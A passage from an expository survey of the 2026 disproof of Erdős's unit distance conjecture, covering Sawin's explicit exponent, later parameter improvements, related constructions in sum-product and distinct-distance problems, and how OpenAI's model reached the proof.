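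Sawin's last major change is to the tower. Let T be the set of ramified primes and m their product. In the tower of Alon and colleagues, the root discriminants can approach 2m once i is included. Sawin starts from the quadratic field Q(√m) and takes only unramified steps, which keep the root discriminant at √(4m). If an odd number of primes in T are congruent to 3 mod 4, then 2 already ramifies in Q(√m), and adjoining i causes no new ramification. In the smallest example, Q(√3) has discriminant 12 and Q(√3, i) has discriminant 144, so both have root discriminant √12.

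For the 13 primes from 3 to 43, √(4m) is about 1.6·10^8, while 2m is about 1.3·10^16. In a tower of the earlier kind with these primes, the main discriminant term in the neighbour rate would rise from 4.7 to 9.5, making the rate negative.

### The formula for δ

Let S be the set of primes that supply the directions, and let k(p) be the power to which p occurs. The ramification index e(p) is 2 if p is 2 or belongs to T, and 1 otherwise. Sawin's gain is the quotient of

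log(1 − 1/R) + ½·log(2π/e) + Σ log(k(p)+1)/(4e(p)) − ⅛·log(4m) − ½·log log √(4m)

and

log(2R·∏ p^(k(p)/(2e(p))) + 1).

The sum and the product run over the primes p in S, and the e in 2π/e is the base of the natural logarithm. The first expression is the neighbour rate and the second is the size rate.

Sawin's data are:

- T consists of the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43.
- S consists of the ten primes from 2 to 29, which ramify in Q(√m), and of 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167 and 179, which stay prime there.
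- The powers k(p) range from 50 for p = 2 to 6 for the largest primes.
- The window has R = 72.

With these data we can see how much each term contributes.

| Term | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 − 1/R) | Steps lost at the edge of the window | −0.014 |
| ½·log(2π/e) | Constants from the units and Louboutin's bound | 0.419 |
| Sum over p ≤ 29 | Choices at the ten ramified primes | 3.571 |
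| Sum over p ≥ 47 | Choices at the other twelve primes | 6.101 |
| −⅛·log(4m) | Discriminant in the class number bound | −4.725 |
| −½·log log √(4m) | Logarithmic factor in the same bound | −1.470 |
| Neighbour rate | | 3.882 |

In the size rate of 275.055, the window accounts for 4.97, the ramified primes for 83.48 and the other primes for 186.60.

A simple rule gives the powers k(p). Raising the power of p from k − 1 to k adds log(1 + 1/k)/(4e(p)) to the neighbour rate and log p/(2e(p)) to the size rate. This increases δ as long as the ratio of the two additions exceeds δ itself, which means

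k < 1/(p^(2δ) − 1).

The factor e(p) cancels. Sawin uses 1/35.5 in place of 2δ and rounds down. For p = 2, the ratio is 0.5 for the first power and 0.0143 for the fiftieth, which is barely above δ. The best radius is found in the same way and is R = 1 + 1/δ, or about 72.

The Golod–Shafarevich criterion limits the number of direction primes. The 13 ramified primes provide 12 generators, so the criterion allows 12²/4 = 36 relations. The unramified tower may need 14, which leaves 22, one for each direction prime. A direction prime that splits in Q(√m) would use two relations, because two prime ideals lie above it, but none of Sawin's direction primes split in this field.

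### Searching for better parameters

Sawin did not optimise the data carefully and suggested a computer search. The next day, May 21, 2026, the blogger nor published an exponent of 1.03172, found with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro, in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). It changes only the data in Sawin's proof.

| | Sawin | nor |
|---|---|---|
| Ramified primes | 13 | 81 |
| Direction primes | 22 | 1264 |
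| Largest direction prime | 179 | 16,063 |
| R | 72 | 32.5 |
| Neighbour rate | 3.882 | 168.749 |
| Size rate | 275.055 | 5319.585 |
| δ | 0.014114 | 0.031722 |

As in OpenAI's proof, more ramified primes help because the number of allowed relations grows quadratically with the number of ramified primes. With 81 ramified primes, the criterion allows 1600 relations. The tower itself uses 82 of them. The 1264 direction primes use the other 1518, one for each prime plus a second for each of the 254 that split in Q(√m).

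Adding primes helps less as the direction primes grow. We can measure the net gain as the increase in the neighbour rate minus δ times the increase in the size rate. A fourteenth ramified prime in Sawin's data would allow five more direction primes, which would add about 1.3 in total, while the larger discriminant would subtract about 0.5. An 82nd ramified prime in nor's data would allow 39 more, but direction primes above 16,000 add only about 0.02 each, or 0.77 together, and the larger discriminant would subtract 0.76. These rough new calculations suggest that adding primes alone brings little improvement beyond this point.

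Choosing different ramified primes still gives a small improvement. A second data set in nor's post uses the first 74 odd primes but replaces 379 with 631. This changes m, and therefore which small primes stay prime in Q(√m) and so need only one relation. The exponent rises to 1.03185. The public table *Erdős unit distance exponent* credits this value to the user mlewko on the forum of Bloom's website, also on May 21.

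Keeping Sawin's 13 ramified primes leaves much less room for improvement. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, treats the choice of the remaining data as an integer optimisation problem. A greedy search gives δ = 0.01517, mainly by replacing the eight direction primes from 5 to 29 with eight primes from 191 to 263 that stay prime in Q(√m). The exchange helps because a ramified prime uses a whole relation but has only half as many prime ideals above it. By the measure used above, 29 is worth about 0.18 and 191 about 0.26. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates good sets of data, then raises δ to 0.01526.

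Emmerich and Cordella later used the same software with 67 ramified primes and obtained 1.031 on June 6, more than two weeks after nor had passed that value.

### Improving the estimates

Further progress required changes to Sawin's proof. These changes appeared in a discussion on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow. *Erdős unit distance exponent* records the main changes, all from May 2026.

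| Exponent | Contributor | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03190 | spiderduckpig | Other ramified primes, with Sawin's proof unchanged |
| 1.03335 | spiderduckpig | A finer count of relations in the Golod–Shafarevich argument |
| 1.03467 | Naslund | Better estimates for the class number, the units and the edges of the window |
| 1.03583 | Naslund | A better bound on the number of points |

The finer count of relations uses a weighted version of the Zassenhaus filtration, which sorts group elements by depth, so that deeper relations count for less, whereas Sawin counts every relation equally.

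Naslund handles the window's edges using the overlap of two regions, as OpenAI's proof did, instead of Sawin's smaller inner window. The improvement to 1.03583 comes from the bound on n. Sawin's packing argument allows for points that are everywhere as close together as the lattice permits, but a typical window contains far fewer points. Naslund estimates the number of points from the volume of the lattice cells.

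With Sawin's data, replacing the packing bound by the average number of points in the window lowers the size rate from 275.1 to 265.8 and raises δ to about 0.0146. A large discriminant makes the cells larger and so reduces the number of points, which offsets a small part of the loss it causes through the class number. After optimising again, Naslund needs only 39 ramified primes.

*A curated collection of optimization constants* (Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026), which includes this table, lists the unit distance exponent as 1.014, with 1.03583 beside it. An asterisk marks the second value as little checked so far. Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* also gives 0.03583 as the best known gain in early July. Emmerich mentions June updates to the MathOverflow discussion that go beyond 1.036.

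### The ceiling near 1.243

Better fields could raise the exponent further, but Sawin proves that this form of the argument cannot give an exponent above 1.24295. The limit holds as long as his lattice and pigeonhole steps stay the same, for any totally real field L, any CM field K over it, any prime ideals of L that split in K, any powers of those ideals and any R.

The proof makes two assumptions that favour the method. It replaces the relative class number by 1, the smallest possible value, so the pigeonhole step over ideal classes loses nothing. It also assumes that each prime p can have f prime ideals of norm p above it in L, all of which split in K. A prime used to the power k then adds ½·log(k+1) to the neighbour rate and ½·k·log p to the size rate.

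Now multiply the neighbour rate by a number c and subtract the size rate. If the result is negative for every choice of R and the powers, δ must be below 1/c. The largest possible value of this difference is at most

−½·c·log 2 − log 2 + c·log(1 − 1/(c+1)) − log(c+1) + ½·Σ max(c·log(k+1) − k·log p),

where the sum runs over all primes and the maximum over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on. For c = 4.116 this equals about −0.00105, and 1/4.116 is 0.24295. (The paper prints the first term with a plus sign, but the stated value requires a minus sign, which nor uses in a script that repeats the calculation.)

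Only seven primes contribute to the sum. The best powers are 5 for the prime 2, 3 for the prime 3, 2 for the prime 5, and 1 for the primes 7, 11, 13 and 17. With R = 5.116, a field that met both assumptions would have a neighbour rate of 2.96 and a size rate of 12.19, so δ would be 0.2429. Its neighbour rate would be lower than Sawin's, but its size rate would be more than twenty times smaller. Sawin's fields need many more primes and much higher powers because they must first overcome the class number bound.

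Even this ideal field stays below a gain of log 2/log 5, about 0.43, the earlier rough estimate for a single split prime. The window and the units cause fixed losses, and it takes several primes to outweigh them. Each additional prime moves the ratio of gain to size closer to that of the larger primes.

No known fields come close to meeting both assumptions. Sawin suggests lowering the ceiling by proving that if L has many small primes that split in K, then the relative class number must be large. Lower bounds for class numbers are hard to prove because L-functions might have zeros very close to 1, called Siegel zeros. The generalised Riemann hypothesis rules these out, so a ceiling that assumes it would also be informative.

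The ceiling of 1.243 is about 0.09 below 4/3, the exponent in the upper bound of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter, so better fields alone could not close the gap. The ceiling applies to one method and is not an upper bound for ν(n), and Naslund's versions of the window and point estimates already fall outside its assumptions. Their gain over an exponent of 1, which is 0.03583, is still less than one sixth of what the ceiling allows.

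### For which n the sets exist

Sawin's theorem gives infinitely many suitable n, and a remark in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* estimates how common they are. The degrees f in the construction are powers of 2. For every sufficiently large field in the tower, there is also a field of half its degree with the same properties, because the relevant Galois groups have 2-power order and contain suitable central elements of order 2. Every sufficiently large power of 2 therefore occurs as a degree.

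With X = e^550.11, a field of degree f gives a set with at most X^f points and, up to a constant factor, at least X^(δf) neighbours per point. For large N, the construction uses the largest available f with X^f ≤ N.

1. Doubling f would make X^f exceed N, so X^f is greater than √N. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least N^(δ/2), up to a constant factor.
2. By the upper bound of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter, a set of n points has at most a constant times n^(1/3) neighbours per point. Hence n is at least N^(3δ/2), again up to a constant factor.
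3. A random subset with at least half of the points still has a fixed proportion of the unit distance pairs on average. Every number from n/2 to n is therefore suitable too, with a smaller constant.

Since 3δ/2 is about 0.021, up to constant factors there is a suitable n between N^0.021 and N, and at least N^0.021 of the numbers up to N are suitable. This is a very small proportion of the numbers up to N, but it is only a lower bound.

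For the remaining n we can combine disjoint copies of a smaller set. The set from step 1 has at most N points, so enough copies fit into N points to use at least half of them. Placing the copies far apart keeps the average number of neighbours at N^(δ/2) or more, up to a constant factor. This gives

ν(N) ≥ N^(1+δ/2)/C′

for every sufficiently large N and some constant C′. With Sawin's δ the exponent is about 1.007. Erdős's conjecture therefore fails for all large n, and not only along a sparse sequence.

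Tseng's certificate in *Erdős unit distance exponent* avoids losing half the gain. It uses 89 ramified primes and gives the exponent 1.03158935 for all sufficiently large n. Tseng combines Sawin's construction with a covering argument for the sizes between one power of 2 and the next.

### Where the new sets overtake the grid

The square grid has an extra exponent of about log 2/log log n. A rough new estimate of the crossover sets this equal to Sawin's gain:

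log log n ≈ log 2/0.014114 ≈ 49.1.

At the crossover, log n is about 2·10^21, so n has roughly 9·10^20 digits. Sawin's construction reaches this size when f is about 2^62. This estimate ignores lower-order terms in the grid's exponent. Including the next terms in the count of primes moves the crossover to log log n of about 49.4.

The first sets in Sawin's family are much smaller. The field generated by the square roots of the 13 primes from 3 to 43 already satisfies all the conditions and has degree 2^13 = 8192. The bound on the number of points then has just under two million digits, and log log n is about 15.3 when n equals this bound. A grid of that size has an extra exponent of about 0.045, more than three times Sawin's guaranteed gain.

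With nor's data, the estimated crossover is earlier, at log log n ≈ 21.9. The smallest field with all 81 square roots has degree 2^81, and its point set has log log n between 62 and 65.4, based on the rates in the table. This is past the estimated crossover, so even the first set in this family has more unit distance pairs than a grid of the same size.

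## Where the same method works and where it fails

In a CM field the only units of absolute value 1 are roots of unity, so the constructions so far took their unit vectors from split primes. Other fields have infinitely many such units. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a short paper that Anthropic hosts, uses these units to disprove the strong form of the conjecture without split primes.

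### Unit vectors from units

Let F be a number field of degree d with r₁ real embeddings, at least one, and r₂ conjugate pairs of complex ones, so that d = r₁ + 2r₂. Fix a real embedding σ. The planar points are the pairs

(σ(x)/2, σ(y)/2),

where x and y run through the integers of F that have absolute value at most M in every embedding. If two points differ by a in x and by b in y, their distance is 1 exactly when a² + b² = 4.

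Let ζ = (a+bi)/2, so that the equation becomes ζ·(a−bi)/2 = 1. Since ζ is a root of z² − az + 1, it is an integer of F(i), and so is its inverse (a−bi)/2. Each solution therefore corresponds to a unit of F(i) whose product with its conjugate under i → −i is 1. These units form a group, and its rank follows from Dirichlet's theorem. F(i) has d pairs of complex embeddings and hence d − 1 independent units, while F has r₁ + r₂ − 1. The rank of the group is the difference, r₂. When F is totally real, r₂ is 0 and the group contains only roots of unity.

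The smallest example of the kind the paper uses is F = Q(θ), where θ is the positive fourth root of 2. It has two real embeddings and one complex pair, and in it

(2θ² − 3)² + (2θ³ − 2θ)² = 1.

The point (2θ² − 3, 2θ³ − 2θ), approximately (−0.172, 0.985), is a unit vector whose coordinates are integers of F. The corresponding unit is (1+iθ)/(1−iθ), which appeared earlier as an example outside CM fields. Its powers give infinitely many more unit vectors whose coordinates are also integers of F.

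The difficulty is that coordinates can become large in the complex embeddings. Sending θ to iθ turns the two coordinates into about −5.83 and −5.74i, and those of higher powers grow exponentially. A unit gives a usable step if the logarithm of its absolute value lies between −T and T in every complex embedding, where T = log(M/4). These logarithms form a lattice in r₂ dimensions. If its cells have volume V, at least T^(r₂)/V units are usable once T is large enough.

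In a fixed field, this gives only a power of log M steps, fewer than the square grid provides. When the degree grows, the outcome depends on the size of V. The Anthropic-hosted paper shows that V is at most e^(Cd) when the root discriminant stays bounded, so the units are dense enough on average. The proof compares the *regulators* of F(i) and F. A field's regulator measures how thinly its units are spread on the logarithmic scale.

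The last step is to find fields in which r₂ is a fixed share of d. The paper starts from Q(√D), where D is the product of the eight primes from 3 to 23. By the Golod–Shafarevich criterion, this field has an infinite unramified tower of totally real fields. Adjoining the square root of √D to each field in the tower gives the fields F. Since √D is positive in half of the real embeddings of each tower field and negative in the other half, half of these embeddings extend to real embeddings of F and half to complex ones, so r₂ = d/4. The root discriminant stays constant, and no prime has to split.

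### Why the published exponent tends to 1

The paper takes M = d², so T is about 2·log d. The number of steps is then at least

(2·log d)^(d/4)·e^(−O(d)),

where O(d) stands for at most a constant times d. Its logarithm is about (d/4)·log log d. The logarithm of n is about 4d·log d, because both x and y range over roughly M^d integers. Dividing one by the other gives (log log d)/(16·log d), and log log n is close to log d. With a smaller constant to absorb the losses, the theorem reads

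ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + c·log log log n/log log n) for infinitely many n.

This refutes the strong form of the conjecture but not the weak one, because the extra exponent tends to 0. With the paper's constants, the final estimate applies only when log d exceeds about 10^147.

The exponent tends to 1 only because the window grows with the degree, and the paper's estimates also work with a fixed window. The losses together are a factor of at most e^(C′d), where C′ does not depend on M, so we can fix T large enough that T^(1/4) exceeds e^(C′+1). The average number of neighbours is then at least a constant times e^d, while n is at most (2M+1)^(2d). Both bounds are exponential in d, so the exponent gain δ is a fixed positive number and the weak form fails too. This step does not appear in the paper, whose closing remarks leave open how far the exponent can be improved. A new calculation with the paper's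 constants gives δ of about 4·10^(−72), far below even the first explicit value, 6.24·10^(−38).

The paper has no named author and does not mention AI. Its argument differs from L. Alpöge's one-page disproof, described earlier, which adjoins i and g square roots to Q and uses ideal classes. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies Levent Alpöge as a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard. Tao calls the square-root version the "Mythos construction" and credits the observation to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic's staff gave the problem to isolated copies of the model. One copy then summarised the solution paths and passed them to others. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model. The construction from units may be one of these routes,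 but neither the paper nor the article confirms this.

Alpöge's argument uses t split primes and takes g to be about C·log t, just enough to overcome a given constant C. Tao's extra exponent of order 1/log log log n comes from letting g grow almost in proportion to t/log t. This exponent is much larger than the published gain from units. When log log n is 1000, the two are about 0.14 and 0.007, before constants.

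### Sums and products

For a finite set A of numbers, let A+A be the set of all sums of two elements and AA the set of all products. The numbers from 1 to N have only 2N − 1 different sums, but the number of different products is N^(2−o(1)). For the powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(N−1) it is the other way round, with 2N − 1 products and N(N+1)/2 sums. The *sum-product conjecture*, which Erdős published in 1976, is that no set can keep both numbers small:

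max(|A+A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2−o(1)).

In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), Bloom, Sawin and colleagues constructed arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers whose sumset A+A and product set AA each have at most |A|^(2−c) elements, for a fixed c > 0. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture had prompted them to try number fields of large degree.

They start from an older example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley, who multiplied every number in an interval by every term of a short geometric progression. A progression of k terms reduces the number of products by a factor of about k. But a progression of the form 1, 2, 4 and so on also stretches the interval by a factor of 2^(k−1), so the reduction is only logarithmic in the size of the set.

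In number fields of high degree, units can replace the progression. Let L be a totally real field of degree f whose root discriminant is below a fixed bound. Let P be the set of integers of L that are close to a large number X in every embedding, and let G be the set of units whose absolute values lie between e^(−Y) and e^Y in every embedding. Up to factors exponential in f, P has X^f elements and G has Y^f. Let A be the set of products u·p with u in G and p in P.

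1. Different pairs (u, p) give different products. Otherwise the ratio w of two elements of P would be a unit other than 1 and close to 1 in every embedding. Then w² + w^(−2) − 2 would be an integer of L with all its values between 0 and 1, and 1 itself excluded. Its norm would be less than 1, so it would have to be 0. That leaves w = 1 or w = −1, and −1 is not close to 1. Hence |A| = |G|·|P|.
2. A product of two elements of G has absolute values between e^(−2Y) and e^(2Y), so there are at most C^f·|G| such products. Even if all products of two elements of P are different, |AA| is at most C^f·|A|²/|G|.
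3. Every element of A has absolute value at most 2X·e^Y in every embedding. The sums therefore lie in a box with at most (C·X·e^Y)^f integers, whereas |A|² is about (XY)^(2f).

We first fix Y so large that |G| outweighs the factor C^f in step 2. We then fix X much larger than e^Y, which makes the number of sums small compared with |A|². Since |A| and both savings grow exponentially in f, the savings are fixed powers of |A|. The construction of unit distances from units involves the same tradeoff, because as the logarithmic range is enlarged, the number of units grows like Y^f and the size of the box grows like e^(Yf).

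The explicit value of c is about 0.00000087. It comes from Y = 1,140,402, X close to e^Y, and fields with root discriminant at most 857.57, a bound due to Hajir and colleagues. Raising the degree by one multiplies |A| by about e^1,140,406 and gains a factor of e in the number of products. The best proved lower bound for real numbers has exponent 4/3 + 10/4407, so the true exponent could still be much smaller than 2.

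An earlier version of the proof used small split primes, and Bloom and colleagues were surprised that these turned out to be unnecessary. The short argument about units in step 1 came from GPT-5.5 Pro, which they used as a sounding board, but they developed the other main ideas themselves.

The unit box G already disproves a stronger conjecture of Erdős about sums and products of k elements of a set A. He expected that, for every k, either the set of sums or the set of products would have nearly |A|^k elements. For every k ≥ 3, a suitable G keeps both sets below |A|^(C·log k/log log k) elements. A split prime becomes useful again for extending the counterexample to remainders modulo a prime p. If p splits completely in L, reduction modulo a prime ideal above p maps the integers of L to these remainders. When the box is small enough compared with p, different elements of A have different remainders,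 and the counterexample still holds.

The sum-product conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that this kind of set cannot give a counterexample in a fixed field, however X and Y grow. The degree of the field therefore has to grow, as it does for unit distances. In a fixed field, if the number of products is smaller than |A|² by a factor of |A|^c for some fixed c > 0, then the number of sums approaches |A|²/2, which is the largest possible order.

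### Distinct distances in the plane

In the distinct distances problem, where fewer distances are better, a square grid of n points gives about n/√(log n). Sawin explains in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues why replacing the grid with a field of high degree does not help.

Take K = L(i), and suppose for simplicity that 2 does not ramify in L. A window of radius R holds about (πR²)^f/D_L points, where D_L is the discriminant of L. The squared distance between two points is an integer of L with values between 0 and 4R² in every embedding, and there are about (4R²)^f/√D_L such integers. There are therefore more possible squared distances than points by a factor of

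(4/π)^f·√D_L.

For the square grid, f = 1 and D_L = 1, so the factor is only 4/π.

Some of the integers counted here are not squared distances. In the grid, every squared distance is a sum of two squares, so its prime factorization cannot contain 3 to an odd power. This rules out a quarter of all whole numbers. In general, a prime ideal of L with norm N that stays prime in K rules out a proportion 1/(N+1) of the integers, which divides the number of possible values by 1 + 1/N. In the grid, the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 together produce the factor √(log n).

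If such a prime p splits completely in L, it has f prime ideals above it, and the number of values falls by a factor of (1 + 1/p)^f. This factor is exponential in f, as the proof would need, but its base is too close to 1. For unit distances, each split prime multiplies the number of steps by 2^f. It would take about 72 split primes near 103 to produce a factor that large here.

Sawin's best case is a field in which all the primes up to some number k contribute. By a theorem of Mertens, the product of the factors 1 + 1/p is then only about as large as log k. For k = 10^6 it is about 15, even though 78,498 primes contribute. For so many primes to split, the Golod–Shafarevich criterion would require at least about 560 ramified primes. The product of the ramified primes has more than 1700 digits, and its fourth root, which is roughly what √D_L contributes per degree in Sawin's economical tower,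 has more than 400.

Towers with infinitely many completely split primes do not remove the difficulty, because the split primes q in such a tower are so sparse that the product of all the factors 1 + 1/q is finite. The theorem of Guth and Katz already rules out a product that exceeds the loss by a fixed factor per degree, since the number of distinct distances would then be at most n^(1−ε) for some ε > 0, which is below their lower bound of order n/log n. Any improvement over the grid is therefore at most a factor of order √(log n).

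### Problems where each prime saves a factor near 2

Counting distinct values does not always lead to factors near 1. Pohoata considers the values of a polynomial g(x, y) when x and y range over a finite set A of real numbers. A polynomial such as x + y or xy has few values on a suitable set. György Elekes conjectured that all polynomials other than those built from a sum or a product in this way have at least |A|^(2−o(1)) values. Pohoata found sets on which

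g(x, y) = x + y + (x − y)²

has at most |A|^(2−c) values for a fixed c > 0.

The set A consists of the integers of L in a box, divided by a product Q of split primes. Multiplying the values of g by Q² turns them into Q(x+y) + (x−y)², where x and y are now integers of L. Modulo any prime ideal above Q, the first term vanishes and the value is a square. Only (p+1)/2 of the p remainders modulo such an ideal are squares. For p = 103, this leaves 52/103, or 50.5%, of the possible values. For distinct distances, a prime ideal of norm 103 leaves 103/104, or 99%, of the possible values, because x² + y² can have any remainder modulo 103.

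With enough split primes, the savings outweigh the discriminant, and the number of values falls by a factor exponential in f. Pohoata combined the fields from the unit distance problem with the local counting in *A combinatorial large sieve for Sidon sets, distances, and norm forms* (2026). The paper predicts many more constructions of this kind.

Besides giving unit distances, the point set of Lee and colleagues has many repeated distances in its subsets. In every subset A with at least two of the n points, some distance occurs for at least a constant times |A|²/n^(1−δ) ordered pairs. Each split prime p contributes a factor of 2p/(p+1) per degree, again close to 2.

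The bound for subsets has two further consequences. If A contains no isosceles triangle (counting three equally spaced points on a line as one), then each point of A has at most one other point of A at any given distance. Each distance therefore occurs for at most |A| ordered pairs, so |A| is at most a constant times n^(1−δ). This confirms a 1980 conjecture of Erdős. If no distance repeats in A, each occurs for two ordered pairs, and |A| is at most a constant times n^((1−δ)/2). Conlon, Fox and others had asked whether every set of n points contains a subset of size n^(1/2−o(1)) without repeated distances. This bound shows that the answer is no. Lee had first used ChatGPT to find a set with no such subset.

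### Unit distances in three dimensions

In three dimensions, the integer grid already beats n by a fixed power of n. The squared distances between the n grid points in a ball of radius about n^(1/3) are whole numbers no larger than a constant times n^(2/3), so by the pigeonhole principle some distance occurs for at least a constant times n^(4/3) pairs. The prime factors of the squared distance m affect the number of pairs much less than in the plane. A whole number is a sum of two squares in about π ways on average, so a number with many such representations must get them from its prime factors. The number of ways to write m as a sum of three squares is √m times a value L(1, χ_m), up to a bounded factor.

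This L-value is a product over the primes, which split or stay prime in a quadratic field that depends on m. A split prime p contributes 1/(1 − 1/p), and a prime that stays prime contributes 1/(1 + 1/p). Arnold Walfisz showed that the product exceeds log log m for infinitely many m, which improves the grid's bound to a constant times n^(4/3)·log log n. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the product cannot grow faster than log log m.

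For the corresponding construction over L, Sawin measures squared lengths with a positive definite quadratic form q in three variables over the integers of L. Let Δ be the norm of the discriminant of q. Ignoring factors that are exponential in f but do not depend on L, we can compare the relevant quantities:

- The window holds about n = R^(3f)/(Δ^(1/2)·D_L^(3/2)) points.
- There are about R^(2f)/D_L^(1/2) possible squared distances.
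- A typical squared distance therefore occurs for about n²·D_L^(1/2)/R^(2f) pairs, which equals n^(4/3)/(Δ^(1/3)·D_L^(1/2)).

To beat n^(4/3), an unusually common distance must make up for the factor Δ^(1/3)·D_L^(1/2). Only the L-value helps with this. Each split prime ideal of norm N contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 1/N) to it, which is only slightly more than 1 + 1/N. Sawin considers this case worse than distinct distances, because the prime ideals that do not split reduce the product here.

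Both of Sawin's calculations concern particular constructions, and neither gives an upper bound on the number of unit distances in space. For distinct distances, Tidor, Yu and Zakharov (2026) proved in *The Erdős distinct distances problem in ℝ³* that any n points in space determine at least n^(2/3−o(1)) of them. The best previous exponent was 3/5. The integer grid has about n^(2/3) distinct distances, so no other lattice can have fewer by a fixed power of n. The proof extends the geometric methods of Guth and Katz.

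In four or more dimensions, the best lower bounds on the number of distinct distances are still those of József Solymosi and Van Vu, according to *On Densities in the Erdős-Falconer Distance Problems over the Integers* (2026). These bounds are smaller than the grid's n^(2/k) distances in k dimensions, so it remains possible that some set has fewer distances than the grid by a factor of a fixed power of n.

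## Where the ideas came from and how the proof was checked

Mathematicians had already developed most parts of the construction to study class groups, build error-correcting codes and pack spheres. In their companion paper, Alon and colleagues trace this history and credit the crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, to Golod and Shafarevich, and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

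### Earlier uses of the ingredients

Ellenberg and Venkatesh published the pigeonhole argument on ideal classes, an idea they share with Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. They used it to bound the number of ideal classes whose ℓ-th power is trivial, for a fixed whole number ℓ.

If the classes of two different split prime ideals P₁ and P₂ of small norm in Q(√−D) differ by a class whose ℓ-th power is trivial, then P₁^ℓ and P₂^ℓ lie in the same class. A single element then generates P₁^ℓ·c(P₂)^ℓ, where c is complex conjugation, and its norm is the ℓ-th power of N(P₁)·N(P₂). Since this element is an integer of Q(√−D) but not an ordinary whole number, its norm must be at least D/4. This is impossible if the prime ideals have small enough norms, so no two of their classes can differ by a class whose ℓ-th power is trivial. If there are M such prime ideals, at most a fraction 1/M of all classes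 have a trivial ℓ-th power.

Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one element from such a coincidence, but the exact size of its denominator mattered. For unit distances, the pigeonhole step has to produce exponentially many elements, but the denominator can be anything as long as it stays fixed.

In 2001, Hajir and Maire published a general method for constructing infinite towers in which chosen primes split completely and only chosen primes ramify. OpenAI's paper presents its own tower as the special case in which no prime ramifies. After 2001, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna further developed the step that makes Frobenius elements trivial.

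Hendrik Lenstra had built codes from infinite class field towers, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman had used lattices from such towers to pack spheres. Codes and sphere packings are naturally problems in many dimensions, so high-dimensional lattices suit them. But the unit distance problem is set in the plane, and Alon and colleagues name the growing degree of the field as a novel ingredient of the disproof. Other mathematicians had counted the elements of absolute value 1 and bounded size in a CM field, but only for a fixed field.

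Even this step had some precedent. Mikhail Belolipetsky and Alexander Lubotzky had used class field towers to count lattices inside a fixed Lie group. Victor Wang, one of the companion paper's nine authors, adds that mathematicians had settled many problems over finite fields using sequences of objects of increasing degree.

### From the prompt to the paper

OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős problems that included the unit distance problem. The model had no special training in mathematics and no additional software to search through proof strategies.

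An AI had also written the prompt, which OpenAI reprints in full. The prompt stated the strong form of the conjecture and required either a complete proof or a complete disproof. Partial progress, such as an upper bound with an exponent below 4/3, would not count, although OpenAI's editors later pointed out that such a bound would be a major advance. The prompt gave no hint that number fields might help and did not favour either answer.

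The model's answer, which OpenAI reproduces word for word, takes up about three pages and contains the whole argument, from the cubic field to the packing bound. OpenAI's researchers examined it closely only after an AI grading pipeline gave it a high probability of being correct. They checked and rewrote it with the help of AI and sent a draft to outside mathematicians. The published version reorganises the proofs and adds references and explanations, but the mathematics has hardly changed. One of the few differences is that the number of split primes now depends on ℓ, the number of ramified primes, instead of on the number of generators.

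After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computation a model uses to produce an answer, and published the measurements with the announcement. They show how reliably the models solve a problem that one of them has already solved, but not the success rate for the whole collection of Erdős problems. Melanie Matchett Wood, another author of the companion paper, warns that the result leaves out all the times when an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong.

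### Turns in the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought that led to the disproof. The summary has more than 75,000 words, according to *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026), a news report on the Chinese site ScienceNet. Because OpenAI rewrote the text, it is better evidence for the order of the ideas than for the model's exact words.

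The first pages alternate between attempts to prove an upper bound and simple constructions that do no better than the grid. The model turns to number fields on page 6, in a passage that ends "Number fields deserve a closer look." Any finite set of points can be replaced by one with algebraic coordinates and the same unit distances, but the degree of these coordinates may be enormous. The model first treats this as an obstacle to proving an upper bound, then suggests that the high degree could be a source of counterexamples.

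Two pages later the model tried a prime that splits completely in a field of high degree. The rough count for the prime 2 gave about n² unit distance pairs, which is impossible. On page 9 it considered a tower with bounded root discriminant in which a fixed prime splits completely, the combination that eventually worked. But it predicted little or no gain over Erdős's rate and moved on.

Much of the next thirty pages is about units of absolute value 1 in fields that are not CM. On page 35 this attempt stalled on the mistaken objection that a lattice of units could have small cells and still have too few points in a cube of fixed size. By Johannes van der Corput's extension of Minkowski's theorem, a cube that reaches from −T to T in each of r dimensions contains at least T^r/V points of any lattice whose cells have volume V, however skewed the lattice is. The Anthropic-hosted paper on norm-one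 tori later used the same count to build a counterexample to the strong form from units.

The decisive passage, on page 39, begins "Suppose optimistically" and sets out the model's assumption that a fixed prime p splits completely into principal prime ideals in CM fields of growing degree. If f is half the degree of the field, this would give about 2^f steps for about p^f points. For p = 2 or 5, this would contradict the upper bound n^(4/3), so something had to be missing. But for a larger p, the gain in the exponent would be compatible with the upper bound and would stay fixed as the degree grows.

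Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the companion paper, writes that from this point the model homed in on the proof "quite methodically". It still had to correct several mistakes:

- Its tower started from an imaginary quadratic field, and the fields above it need not be CM. On page 46 it switched to totally real fields and added i afterwards.
- It had been counting only principal ideals, although the pigeonhole principle guarantees many ideals in some class and not necessarily in the trivial one. On page 41 it had considered comparing two ideals of the same class, but rejected the idea because a generator of their ratio need not have absolute value 1. The solution, on pages 49 and 50, was to divide the generator by its conjugate.
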